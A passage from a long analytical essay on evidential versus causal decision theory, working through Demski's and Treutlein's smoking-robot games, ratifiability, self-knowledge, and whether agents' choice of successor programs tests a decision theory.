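Work on self-modification also supports judging by present values. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has agents evaluate possible changes to themselves by their current utility function, and proves that such agents will not choose to change that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes "realistic" agents, which judge the future by their current function, from "hedonistic" agents, which judge it by the function they will have later. A hedonistic robot might give itself a function that any outcome would satisfy.

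Type-matched valuation doesn't create that temptation, because it scores each world by the function the robot already has there, not by one it could install. If a smoke-lover builds a successor that values smoking at −1, Treutlein's formula still counts a missed cigarette as a loss of 10. So the objection to hedonistic agents doesn't apply to type-matched valuation. A rule of keeping their present values doesn't determine how the robots should act, since they don't know which values they have now.

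Philosophers have faced the same problem with human choices. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that a person can't calculate the value of some experiences, such as becoming a parent, before having them. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew replied that the person should treat her own utility function as one more unknown fact about the world. She lists the functions she might have and scores each possibility by the function she would have in that case. Treutlein proposed the same step for the robots.

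*Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew, 2017) gives an example in which 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3, and 30% at −12. Someone with no better evidence about herself could use these percentages as her probabilities, which would give parenthood an expected value of 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8.

Paul objects that a person who chooses like this is alienated from her decision, because she relies on what other people value. Pettigrew answers that she is using their experience as evidence about herself. If she learned that their tastes were nothing like hers, she would stop relying on it.

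His answer is less convincing for the robots. Pettigrew's prospective parent can't find out what she needs to know, but a non-smoke-lover's decision module already has the right utility function. If a tenth of the robots are smoke-lovers, type-matched valuation makes the non-smoke-lover ignore that function and smoke because of what the other robots are like. A robot's own function never affects its choices under this rule, so it is hard to see how the function still guides the robot.

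Whether a robot should use type-matched valuation depends on what the +10 measures. If it measures pleasure that only smoke-lovers get from smoking, a robot that wants pleasure should use type-matched valuation, because it should care whether it would actually feel any. Both types then want the same thing and differ only in what gives it to them. But if the +10 measures how strongly a robot favours smoking, whether or not it enjoys it, a smoke-lover that counts the full 10 in every world is making no mistake. Demski's wording supports both readings. He introduces smoke-lovers as robots "who like smoking" and the others as indifferent to it, which suggests a difference in enjoyment, as in the original story. But he also writes that smoke-lovers "ascribe" +10 to smoking, which could describe a preference without any pleasure.

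If the +10 measures only how strongly a robot favours smoking, own-utility valuation is a fair model of an agent whose preferences drive its behaviour without its knowledge. Treutlein is right that the two factors rest on different knowledge, but this follows from Demski's decision to hide the utility function from only one module, not from an arithmetic error.

### Using the hidden function twice

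A decision theory could also make the two factors match by treating the robot's type as known in both, whereas type-matched valuation treats it as unknown in both. Isaacs and Levinstein propose such theories, which they call "self-confident". These theories condition the agent's probabilities on the beliefs, preferences and options she actually has, even if she doesn't know what they are.

They support this with the example of Jane, a bettor who gives rain a probability of one half but is only 50% sure that this is her probability. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her probability for rain is not one half and costs her $1 if it is. By the standard formula she should accept, although she is certain to lose because her probability is one half, whereas a self-confident agent would decline.

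Another of their examples is close to Demski's. Susan wants to smoke and is offered a Camel, but she doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She does in fact prefer Camels, and she believes that people who do are more likely to have a condition that causes cancer. Under standard EDT, she shouldn't smoke, because accepting the Camel would be evidence that she prefers Camels. Self-confident EDT takes her preference as given, so accepting the Camel provides no new evidence, and she smokes.

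The same method works for the robots. A self-confident smoke-lover calculates as if it were certain of its type, so smoking is worth −90 and not smoking −100. For a non-smoke-lover, smoking is worth −1 and not smoking 0. Smoke-lovers therefore smoke and non-smoke-lovers don't, which gives an average of −45 under both the evidential and the causal formulas.

One obvious objection is that a self-confident robot couldn't understand its own behaviour. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a self-confident agent might watch herself make a bet that she expects to lose. They reply that an agent who doesn't know her own preferences can't fully follow the standard theory's reasoning either. Demski's robots already lack that knowledge. A designer who couldn't give a robot self-knowledge could still give it the benefits by programming it to choose as a self-confident agent would.

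But the robots wouldn't all make this change themselves. Isaacs and Levinstein cite I. J. Good's 1967 theorem to argue that an agent should expect to choose better with probabilities conditioned on the truth about her situation. The theorem assumes that acts and states are independent, and that the agent uses the same utility function whatever the truth turns out to be. The second assumption fails here even for a causal robot, because if the robot turned out to be a smoke-lover, a self-confident successor would act on a smoke-lover's utility function. That successor would behave like an oracle successor, so a causal non-smoke-lover would value it at half a point less than a successor that never smokes.

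## Is causal decision theory the right theory to switch to?

In Demski's game, a causal robot with own-utility valuation always makes the best choice for its type. Treutlein doubted that CDT handles hidden preferences so well in general. In the same comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he changed the payoffs so that a causal robot chooses wrongly and an evidential robot chooses correctly.

### Smoking only before destruction

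In Treutlein's version, the robots don't care whether they survive. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy, but afterwards it becomes sick and loses 100. It therefore gains from smoking only if the hunter is going to destroy it. The hunter still destroys all smoke-lovers and no other robots.

| | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter spares the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover doesn't smoke | 0 | 0 |
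| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Non-smoke-lover doesn't smoke | 0 | 0 |

Every smoke-lover is on the hunter's list, so every smoke-lover would get 10 by smoking. But a causal smoke-lover assigns only probability 0.5 to being on the list, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40. Not smoking is worth 0, so the agent doesn't smoke.

An evidential smoke-lover evaluates smoking using the probability that it is a smoke-lover given that it smokes. Treutlein argued that non-smoke-lovers never have a reason to smoke, whatever they believe, so a robot that smokes must be a smoke-lover. Smoking is then worth about +10, so evidential smoke-lovers smoke.

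Exploration complicates this a little. If all the smoke-lovers smoke, and one non-smoke-lover in a thousand smokes by exploring, then 99.9% of smokers are smoke-lovers. Smoking is worth 9.9 to a smoke-lover, so the pattern is stable. But if only explorers smoke, a smoker is equally likely to be either type, and smoking is worth −40 under EDT too. Evidential smoke-lovers start to prefer smoking only when more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers, so smoke-lovers must already smoke over nine times as often as non-smoke-lovers. Whether EDT gets this case right therefore depends on how the other robots behave, but CDT gets it wrong regardless.

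When evidential smoke-lovers smoke, the average payoff is about 5, compared with about 0 in a causal population. This time, the "Why Ain'cha Rich?" argument favors the evidential robots over the causal ones.

A causal robot would smoke if it knew that more than 90% of robots were smoke-lovers. But Treutlein suspected that unless a robot is certain of its type from the start, some payoffs will always make CDT wrongly decline to smoke. Suppose 99% of robots are smoke-lovers, but smoking and surviving is worth −1,000 to a smoke-lover instead of −90. The expected value of smoking is then 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so a causal smoke-lover declines.

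(Type-matched valuation doesn't help here, because it values smoking at 5 − 50 = −45 for both types.)

Demski had suggested that CDT may fail in Newcomb's problem because the usual account of what causes what is wrong there. With the right account, CDT might always do at least as well as EDT. Treutlein pointed out that his own case doesn't seem to involve a causal mistake, since the robots are right that smoking has no effect on the hunter's list.

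Philosophers had built similar cases before. According to *smoking lesion as a counterexample to cdt*, Andy Egan turned the original smoking lesion problem into a counterexample to CDT and claimed that a systematic change would do this for any counterexample to EDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that many such cases, including Egan's, rely on the fact that an agent's choice gives her information, which she should take into account.

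### The magic sword

Another reader replied to Treutlein that CDT gets his case right, and retold it as a story about a magic sword. In a kingdom of good and evil people, some don't know which they are. The sword leads a good person to heroic deeds but makes an evil person itch terribly for life. By a good person's values, taking the sword is worth +10 if she turns out to be good and −90 if she turns out to be evil, the same figures as for Treutlein's smoke-lover. An evil person sees no value in heroism and dreads the itch.

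The reader argued that if most people in the kingdom are evil, someone who is secretly good shouldn't touch the sword, because as far as she knows she is probably evil. A real person might get a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword safely and infer that she is good, since an evil person wouldn't feel that. But that inference relies on introspection, which the robots lack. Without such evidence, the reader found the case for leaving the sword alone intuitively very strong.

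That is a good answer for a kingdom of causal agents. People there take the sword only by accident, so with equal numbers of good and evil people, those who take it are as likely to be evil as good. Someone about to take it would have no reason to think she was safe.

But Treutlein's argument relies on the evidence from taking the sword, not on a warm feeling. In a kingdom where good people regularly take the sword and evil people don't, taking it is strong evidence of being good. Good people there gain 10 each, and only the occasional explorer gets the itch. A causal agent who moved to this kingdom would still refuse the sword, because she would give herself an even chance of being evil. The reply therefore justifies caution where everyone is cautious, but it doesn't justify ignoring the evidence when taking the sword provides some.

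### When causal robots switch to EDT

If causal robots can choose successors in Treutlein's game, the smoke-lovers have a reason to abandon CDT. Suppose they can install an evidential successor with a utility oracle, and that these successors have settled into the better pattern, in which they smoke if the robot is a smoke-lover and not otherwise. At even odds of being either type, a causal robot values its options as follows:

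| | Install the evidential successor | Stay causal |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50 | 0 |

The smoke-lovers switch and the non-smoke-lovers stay. Each smoke-lover expects 5 from its successor but gets 10, because it is on the hunter's list.

The non-smoke-lovers' −50 depends on a figure that the reader with the sword disputed. The reader thought a non-smoke-lover should assign 0 to the imagined case where it smokes and is then destroyed, since it wouldn't live to be sick. With that change, non-smoke-lovers value both options at 0 and have no preference. This doesn't affect the smoke-lovers, whose calculation ignores what the other type does.

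Causal robots can leave CDT more easily than evidential robots can leave EDT, because they disregard what their choice of successor reveals.

Accepting EDT is not why they leave, though. A causal smoke-lover would give the same +5 to any program that smoked only in smoke-lovers. She is like the causal agent who commits to taking one box in Newcomb's problem because of what the commitment will cause.

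### The forgetful football fan

Demski called Treutlein's case an "excellent example", and later wrote that it had helped bring him close to giving up on CDT. He then devised a more ordinary example about a football fan who keeps forgetting which team is her favourite. When she buys merchandise on impulse, she almost always picks the right team. She loves having her own team's things and hates having another team's. She is now looking at mugs for several teams.

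Suppose there are four teams, that the right mug is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, and that 95% of her purchases are right. By the evidential formula, buying a mug is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so she buys one. By the causal formula, each mug has a one in four chance of being right, which makes it worth 2.5 − 7.5 = −5, so she doesn't buy one.

This story could have the same flaw as the original smoking lesion problem, because it isn't clear why someone who follows a decision theory would be drawn to the right team. Demski solves this by adding a tiny bonus to the value a fan calculates for anything connected with her favourite team. An evidential fan finds all the mugs equally good, so the bonus breaks the tie and she buys the right one. A causal fan calculates that buying nothing is better than any mug by 5, so the bonus is too small to change her choice.

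Demski concluded that EDT mistakes evidence for influence, and that CDT avoids this error but makes another by ignoring the evidence, so the fan misses something useful she could learn from her choice. He wanted a rule that would use the evidence from a choice without treating the choice as a way to change what it reveals.

### The "gain" rule

Demski made his first attempt in his reply to Treutlein. For a choice between two acts, he proposed comparing each act with its alternative while keeping the beliefs that go with the act:

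Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(the other act))

The first term is the ordinary evidential value of a. The agent calculates the second by updating her beliefs as if she had chosen a, then working out causally what would happen if she took the other act instead. She chooses the act with the larger gain.

In Demski's own game, suppose that smoke-lovers smoke and non-smoke-lovers don't. A robot that smokes is then almost certainly on the list. In that case, smoking is worth −90 to a smoke-lover and not smoking is worth −100, so smoking has a gain of 10. A robot that doesn't smoke is almost certainly safe. In that case, not smoking is worth 0 to a smoke-lover and smoking would be worth +10, so not smoking has a gain of −10. The smoke-lover therefore smokes.

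Demski worried that this was circular, because it assumes that smoke-lovers smoke. In his game, the assumption is unnecessary, because both terms of the gain include the same loss from destruction, which cancels out. A smoke-lover therefore gains 10 from smoking, whatever its chance of being on the list.

The loss doesn't cancel in Treutlein's game, where smoking is good or bad depending on whether the hunter comes. Demski thought that smoking would have a gain of 10 there and not smoking a gain of 0. Treutlein showed that the second figure was wrong. If y is the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it doesn't smoke, the gain from not smoking is:

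0 − (10y − 90(1 − y)) = 90 − 100y

This is larger than 10 whenever y is below 0.8. With equal numbers of the two types, y is at most about one half, so the gain from not smoking is at least about 40, and smoke-lovers who follow the rule don't smoke. A robot that doesn't smoke looks likely to be a non-smoke-lover, and the hunter would spare a non-smoke-lover. The smoke-lover therefore credits not smoking with avoiding a sickness that it would have died too early to suffer.

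Treutlein also noted that the rule resembled Ralph Wedgwood's 2013 Benchmark Theory, which follows CDT when one act is better in every state and is closer to EDT otherwise. He suspected that such rules could produce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Demski agreed that his rule did less than he had thought.

### Choices that survive being made

In his next attempt, Demski stopped comparing one act's gain with another's. He required only that an act be the best causal intervention once the agent accounts for having chosen it. He later recognised this as Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement from *The Logic of Decision*.

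In the notation used for the two theories, an act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B:

Σ P(S | A) × u(S & A) ≥ Σ P(S | A) × u(S & B)

The left side is the evidential value of A. The right side evaluates B using the probabilities conditional on A, whereas EDT would use those conditional on B. The agent learns from her choice and then compares the options causally.

Supporters of both theories have used ratifiability. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as a guide for people who use Jeffrey's framework, where the act with the highest value may not be the one worth choosing. It was supposed to lead them to an act that maximizes expected utility in Leonard Savage's framework, which keeps acts separate from states. Schwarz says that a popular response to cases like Egan's in the early 1980s was to add ratifiability to CDT as a requirement.

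In Demski's smoking game, each type of agent has exactly one ratifiable choice. Whatever a smoke-lover learns from its choice, smoking is 10 better than not smoking, so only smoking is ratifiable. For a non-smoke-lover, smoking is always 1 worse, so only not smoking is ratifiable.

Demski also considered a computer that a cosmic ray may have caused to malfunction. Suppose some action would be strong evidence of a malfunction, and the safe response to a malfunction is to shut down. An agent that took into account that it had chosen the action would prefer to shut down, so the action isn't ratifiable. CDT on its own might miss this evidence. But Demski doubted that decision theory was the right protection against cosmic rays, since a damaged computer may not follow its decision rule. He thought redundant calculations and memory would help more.

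### Several ratifiable choices, or none

In Treutlein's game, a smoke-lover can have two ratifiable options. If the other smoke-lovers smoke, a robot that smokes knows the hunter will almost certainly destroy it, so it is glad to smoke. A robot that doesn't smoke has little reason to think it is on the list, so smoking looks dangerous and it is glad to refrain. The football fan has even more ratifiable options. Whichever mug she chooses, she then has reason to think it is the right one and doesn't want to exchange it. If she chooses to buy nothing, she has no reason to trust any of the mugs.

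Schwarz mentions the rule of choosing the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility. A smoke-lover in Treutlein's game that calculates expected utility by the causal formula won't smoke, because smoking is worth −40 before it learns anything from its choice. The evidential formula favours smoking in that game, but Demski found a variation in which it fails. Suppose smoke-lovers also count being a smoke-lover as a loss of 1,000. Smoking would then be worth about −990. Not smoking leaves at least an even chance of being the other type, so it is worth −500 or better. The evidential formula therefore picks not smoking, although refraining doesn't change the agent's type.

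Demski first took this to mean that an agent should use CDT to choose among its ratifiable options. But CDT needs probabilities, and the agent's probabilities depend on which option it expects to choose. He decided there was no good way to settle this from outside, since choosing between the options was the same problem as choosing an act.

Some problems have no ratifiable option unless the agent can choose at random. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern 2018) describes a predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, she expects the agent not to choose. An agent who chooses either box has reason to think that the money is in the other one, so neither choice is ratifiable. But if the agent lets a fair coin decide, each box is equally likely to hold the money, and the agent has no reason to prefer any other choice.

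Halpern proves that a ratifiable choice, possibly a random one, always exists if two conditions hold. First, randomizing must not itself make the agent worse off. Second, it must provide no special information, so that a coin toss between red and blue is evidence exactly halfway between the evidence from choosing red and the evidence from choosing blue. The proof uses the same fixed-point theorem that game theorists use to show that equilibria exist.

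The second condition fails if the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever she predicts a random choice. No choice is then ratifiable, because anyone who tosses a coin would rather take the red box, while anyone who takes the red box has reason to prefer the blue one, and vice versa.

William Harper thought cases with no ratifiable act were pathological and was content for causal theory to give no advice in them. Halpern doesn't think a penalty for randomizing is pathological, since choosing at random takes mental effort. He thinks an agent should do what CDT recommends and accept some regret afterwards. Demski allowed random choices and used them to argue that CDT and EDT agree in all but extreme cases.

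### Choosing a successor ratifiably

Ratifiability can also be applied to the choice in Demski's game between staying evidential and installing an oracle successor. Suppose that smoke-lovers switch and non-smoke-lovers stay, apart from exploration at one in a thousand. Each pair of values gives switching first and staying second, and each row uses the same probability throughout:

| | P(smoke-lover) | Smoke-lover: switch, stay | Non-smoke-lover: switch, stay |
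|---|---|---|---|
| Given that the robot switches | 99.9% | −89.9, −99.9 | −100.9, −99.9 |
| Given that the robot stays | 0.1% | −0.090, −0.100 | −0.101, −0.100 |

An evidential smoke-lover compares switching in the first row (−89.9) with staying in the second (−0.1), so it stays. Whether an option is ratifiable depends instead on how the two options compare within a row. In both rows, smoke-lovers prefer to switch and non-smoke-lovers prefer to stay.

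The result doesn't depend on these probabilities. If P is the robot's probability of being a smoke-lover after it accounts for its choice, switching is better by 10P for a smoke-lover and worse by P for a non-smoke-lover. Exploration keeps P above zero, so each type has only one ratifiable choice. The average payoff rises to about −45, and non-smoke-lovers no longer prevent smoke-lovers from switching.

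However, these values assume that a robot that stays will go back to ordinary EDT and hardly ever smoke. If it also chose ratifiably when offered a cigarette, it would smoke if it was a smoke-lover and refuse otherwise. The oracle successor would do the same, so the robot would gain nothing by switching, and even a tiny installation cost would make staying better.

In Treutlein's game, a successor can still help such a robot. A smoke-lover that expects to settle on not smoking gets 0 if it keeps its own program. A successor that smokes only if the robot is a smoke-lover is worth 10P to it, which is positive whatever the robot learns from its choice, so installing that successor is the only ratifiable option. But a causal successor with a utility oracle wouldn't help if it kept its probability of being a smoke-lover at one half, because it would value smoking at −40 and so wouldn't smoke.

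## Does the result survive self-knowledge, and does it favour either theory?

The oracle successor smokes if and only if the robot is a smoke-lover. An evidential successor can do the same if its beliefs include the oracle's answer, so this behaviour does not require the causal formula, although it has seemed to so far.

### An evidential successor that knows its type

In Demski's robots, only the decision module uses the utility function. Suppose a robot installs an evidential successor and connects the oracle to its epistemic module as well. In a smoke-lover, this successor is certain of its type before it decides anything, so smoking can't tell it anything new. It values smoking at 10 − 100 = −90 and not smoking at −100, so it smokes. In a non-smoke-lover, smoking is worth −1 and not smoking is worth 0, so it doesn't smoke. (Isaacs and Levinstein's self-confident agent makes the same calculation,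 but it only acts as if it knew its preferences.)

A robot that wants its successor to act on its true preferences can therefore keep the evidential formula and repair the beliefs. The same repair works in Treutlein's game, where smoking pays only if the hunter is coming. Smoking is the best act for a smoke-lover in both games, and this is what smoke-lovers' successors do:

| Successor | Demski's game | Treutlein's game |
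|---|---|---|
| Evidential, doesn't know its type | Hardly ever smokes | Smokes if enough other smoke-lovers do |
| Causal, doesn't know its type | Smokes | Doesn't smoke |
| Either kind, knows its type | Smokes | Smokes |

The causal formula compensates for the missing knowledge in Demski's game because smoking is worth 10 more to a smoke-lover whether or not it is on the list. In Treutlein's game, whether smoking is worthwhile depends on what is on the list, so the causal formula can't compensate for not knowing that.

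The robots would be no keener on the self-knowing evidential successor than on the causal one. They rank successors by what the successors would do and what installing them would reveal, and these two would behave identically. Smoke-lovers therefore also install the evidential one at 1.25 times the exploration rate, and nearly every robot stays as it is. So the robots refuse a successor that would act on preferences they can't see, whether it uses CDT or EDT.

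Self-knowledge is rarely perfect, and an imperfect kind helps EDT surprisingly little. Suppose the successor's beliefs include a report of its type that is correct with probability q. Among robots with a "smoke-lover" report, a share q really are smoke-lovers, so the earlier formula for unequal populations applies to them. If q is above 0.9, a fraction 10 − 9/q of the smoke-lovers in that group smoke. Since a share q of all smoke-lovers get the correct report, about 10q − 9 of all smoke-lovers smoke. With an exploration rate of one in a thousand, this gives:

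| Reliability of the report | Evidential smoke-lovers that smoke |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | about 0.15% |
| 80% | about 0.2% |
| 95% | about 50% |
| 99% | about 90% |
| 99.9% | about 99% |

A causal smoke-lover smokes in Demski's game however unreliable the report is. In Treutlein's game it has its own threshold. After a "smoke-lover" report, smoking is worth 100q − 90 to it, so it smokes only if q is above 0.9. This threshold depends on the payoffs and would be lower if smoking were worth more relative to what the robot stands to lose.

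### Knowing only what one will do

Later in 2017, Demski proved that EDT and CDT permit exactly the same choices when an agent knows how likely it is to take each act, even if it doesn't know its utility function.

In his proof, an agent first settles on a mixed strategy, which is a probability for each act, and then acts. He makes three assumptions:

1. The agent takes every act with at least the exploration probability ε.
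2. The agent knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates its acts, and the strategy must still be acceptable in light of that knowledge. (This is ratifiability, applied to strategies.)
3. Nothing influences the act except the strategy.

Let D be the strategy, A the act, and S some state of the world that the act can't affect, such as the hunter's list. S may well be correlated with D, since a robot's utility function influences both. But by the third assumption, whatever connects S to the act has to pass through D. Once the agent knows D, the act therefore tells it nothing more about S:

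P(S | A & D) = P(S | D)

EDT weights outcomes by the left side of the equation and CDT by the right, so they assign the same value to every act. The first assumption keeps the left side defined. Both theories also place the same limits on which strategies an agent may adopt, so they permit the same ones. Demski calls this a version of the tickle defence, in which the strategy takes the place of the craving.

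His own robots show how much depends on the second assumption. In their equilibrium, smoke-lovers smoke at 1.5ε and non-smoke-lovers at ε. A robot that knew it would smoke at 1.5ε would know it was a smoke-lover, and would no longer be indifferent. Whatever the robot infers from its strategy, smoking stays 10 better for a smoke-lover, as it did when ratifiability was applied to single acts, so evidential smoke-lovers smoke as often as the exploration rule allows.

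In Treutlein's game, knowing the strategy is less useful than knowing the type. Smoking and refraining can both be ratifiable for a smoke-lover, and both theories then permit either choice. The theorem shows only that the two theories permit the same choices, so an evidential and a causal agent could still choose differently.

The theorem is also a problem for evidentialists who like EDT because it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor foresees an agent's strategy but not the outcome of any random draw. An agent who knows that she will almost certainly take one box believes that the million is almost certainly there, and she would believe this even if she took both. Taking both is then worth $1,000 more, so she can't approve of one-boxing once she knows it is her strategy. Demski accepted this, and thought such problems called for updateless reasoning, bargaining and similar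 methods rather than a better account of what would happen if an agent acted otherwise.

### How much do the assumptions ask?

An agent could know its own strategy by reading its source code or from experience of similar decisions. Demski also proved an approximate version, which requires the agent's beliefs about its strategy to be proportionally close to the truth and its choices to vary smoothly with its beliefs. A robot that couldn't tell a smoking rate of 1.5 in a thousand from a rate of 1 in a thousand would be back in the original equilibrium, though the rates differ by only a twentieth of a percentage point.

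The third assumption worried him more. He admitted that it demands "an absurd degree of trust" in the agent's randomization, and Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, called it the hardest to accept. He first defended it by arguing that an agent learns what causes what by experimenting. If something hidden influences its supposedly random choices, a causal agent will mistake causes of its acts for effects.

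The 2018 post adds a different argument, that an agent shouldn't hold beliefs about the results of its acts that keep turning out to be false. In a game of matching pennies where the opponent sees the agent's move before choosing, the agent always wins 0. But a causal agent may believe, each time, that the side it isn't going to pick would have won 1. It then picks whichever side it least expects to pick, and continues to expect a half from each. Demski adds the option of declining to play, worth a quarter. An agent that expects 0 from playing should take the quarter, but one that expects a half will keep playing and winning 0.

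This is a reason to make causal expectations match evidential ones, but only for acts the agent keeps taking, because experience can't correct its beliefs about acts it never takes. In XOR blackmail, the evidential agent pays and the causal agent refuses. Each correctly predicts what follows its own choice, so neither has errors to learn from.

Philosophers studying deliberation have found a similar agreement between the theories. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a feedback loop first analysed by Skyrms. An agent's leaning towards an act is evidence about the world. That evidence changes the expected utilities, which in turn change her leaning. As this repeats, she takes in the evidence her act would have provided, so the act itself provides less new evidence. Skyrms had shown that Eells's and Jeffrey's view of deliberation doesn't reliably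 make the theories agree, even on Eells's and Jeffrey's own assumptions. Huttegger drops one of those assumptions and finds wider agreement, with conflict remaining only when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

Demski's robots can't enter this loop, because their epistemic modules don't receive information about which action the robots are inclined to take. The robots therefore fail the condition for the tickle defence. The defence requires agents to know their own beliefs and desires, and *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) extends this condition to their deliberation, which they may come to know by observing it.

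Demski didn't think advanced AI systems faced any fundamental barrier to introspection. He pointed to work on probabilistic truth, reflective oracles and logical induction, which are mathematical constructions that let a reasoner hold beliefs about itself without paradox. He also wrote that an AI system that couldn't think about itself at all would hardly need a decision theory. He conceded that the theorem alone gave little support for such a broad view. The constructions show that self-knowledge is possible in principle, but they don't guarantee that any particular machine will have it, and someone could still build the smoking robots, which lack it.

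Many philosophers would reject the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that decision theory should address every possible decision problem, realistic or not, and Lewis had already objected that a theory of rationality should advise agents who don't know their own minds. On that view, the robots count against EDT however rare they are. But Treutlein's robots are just as possible, and they count against CDT. Anyone who insists on covering agents without self-knowledge has to accept both cases, so neither theory passes.

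### Is the choice of a successor a test of a theory?

If a theory were refuted whenever its followers abandoned it, that would be a bigger problem for CDT than for EDT.

A causal agent will commit itself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor hasn't made its prediction yet. It can do this by writing a successor. If it expects the predictor to read the successor's code, it writes a program that takes one box, even though it would always take both itself. If the predictor has already studied the original agent, a new program can't change the prediction, and one that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more.

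Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the program that results. It takes one box if the predictor examined it after its creation, and both boxes if the prediction came from studying the original agent. If it builds successors in turn, they keep the same cut-off. (The agent has no reason to include the exception if it is sure that every prediction will come later, since a plain one-boxing program would then do as well.)

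The cut-off leaves such an agent open to blackmail. For example, a researcher might already have a causal agent's source code and be able to release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. She will stop the virus for $100 million, and she releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can still rewrite itself before she decides, but she won't see the new code. By the causal formula, rewriting itself to refuse can't deter her and can only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so the agent stays willing to pay. She foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays her the $100 million.

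People who work on these problems disagree about successors like this. One complaint is that they are opaque, because predicting what a causal agent will do requires working out what it would turn itself into, and the successor is usually harder to understand than the original agent. Another is that they lack a rationale of their own, since anyone with good reasons to like the successor's rule would argue for that rule directly. A commenter replied that if we trust an agent's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. The commenter agreed that such successors are unsatisfying to think about, but didn't see why that made the original agent a bad one to build. The complaint and the reply can both be right, because the complaint is about which theory is true, while the reply is about whether an agent is safe to run.

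According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can also answer that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is irrational. Some version of this answer must be true, even if it sounds evasive, because an agent's choice of successor depends partly on what its surroundings happen to reward. If someone paid a million dollars to every agent that chose its acts in alphabetical order, becoming such an agent would be rational under both theories, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is the correct decision theory.

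The smoking robots avoid that complication because the hunter ignores their programs, but their choice is a poor test for a different reason. Nearly all evidential robots refuse the oracle successor under own-utility valuation, and all install it under type-matched valuation. Their choice therefore depends on the valuation, which is what Demski and Treutlein disagree about. Even if every robot switched, that would not favour CDT. Type-matched robots value the self-knowing evidential successor at −45, the same as the causal one, and would install it instead if the penalty for installing it were slightly smaller.

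A theory might still get some credit if its followers don't want to replace themselves. Demski discusses a theorem by Sam Eisenstat about when an agent won't envy another agent's actions. The theorem requires, roughly, that the agent expect the same utility from acting in general as from the particular act it will choose. That holds whenever causal and evidential expectations agree, though Demski notes that they may not have to. Even then, the theorem compares only sequences of actions, so an agent that envied nobody's actions could still want to rewrite itself. Any support this gives goes to agents for whom the two theories coincide.

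### Verdicts and reasons

Much of the argument over the robots starts from the verdict that smoke-lovers ought to smoke, and concludes that the case favours CDT because CDT tells them to. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, thinks this reasoning is backwards, and quotes Demski's remark that CDT solves the problem "correctly" as an example of it.

He compares it to the reasoning of a friend who finds it intuitive that he should play a certain dice game, can't work out the odds, and so assigns high probabilities to the outcomes in which he wins, using his conclusion to choose his premises. For DiGiovanni, to say that someone should do A is only to say that there are decisive reasons for A. Any justification for the verdict comes from those reasons, and the feeling that it is right adds nothing to them. Adjusting verdicts and principles until they fit doesn't help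 if the verdicts still count as evidence in their own right.

DiGiovanni shares the intuition that one should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, seemingly because deciding isn't a matter of managing the news. But he also feels strongly that he should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of himself, because the copy is bound to do whatever he does, and that sounds like managing the news. He prefers to ask whether evidence of good outcomes is worth pursuing in itself, and whether a person can in some sense bring about what her copy does. He would let the answers decide both cases instead of looking for a formula that delivers both verdicts.

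He considers the obvious reply that a strong intuition may track good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. He allows that this is possible but thinks the intuition is weak evidence of such reasons. We can learn how well our intuitions predict reasons that are easy to state, because we discover those quickly. The reply depends on reasons that take years to articulate, and we get little feedback on those. He says he would change his mind if someone showed that a person's philosophical hunches had a good track record. That seems fair, though it asks more of verdicts than of reasons. He defends the difference by saying that finding a reason compelling isn't a prediction, so it has no track record to check, but a critic could say the same of finding a verdict compelling.

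The verdict on Demski's robots meets this demand better than most because it rests on a simple reason. Smoking leaves a smoke-lover 10 better off whether or not the hunter has its number. DiGiovanni's own example of a reason that needs no further support is that one should prefer an act that would certainly cause better consequences. A committed evidentialist can still ask why causing better consequences is what matters, so the reason doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show what the two sides disagree about.

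That reason doesn't apply in Treutlein's game, because smoking is better for a smoke-lover on the list and worse for one that isn't. The case for smoking there is that the choice carries information the robot would be foolish to ignore. The two verdicts rest on different reasons, and we can't work out how to weigh those reasons by counting the cases each theory gets right.

Average payoffs aren't a neutral test either. DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have argued that we can't choose a decision theory by asking which performs best, because the theories disagree about what performing well under uncertainty means. Comparing the causal robots' average of −45 with the evidential robots' −50 measures how whole populations do under each rule. An evidential robot in Demski's game instead judges a choice by the payoff it should expect given that choice, and by that measure a smoke-lover that smokes is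 doing badly.

His view also makes self-modification less of a problem for the agent's original theory. He holds that an agent can add a commitment to its theory because the theory recommends it, without adopting a new theory to explain it. A causal agent that builds a one-boxing program can remain a causal theorist, and an evidential robot that installed a causal successor could go on believing in EDT.
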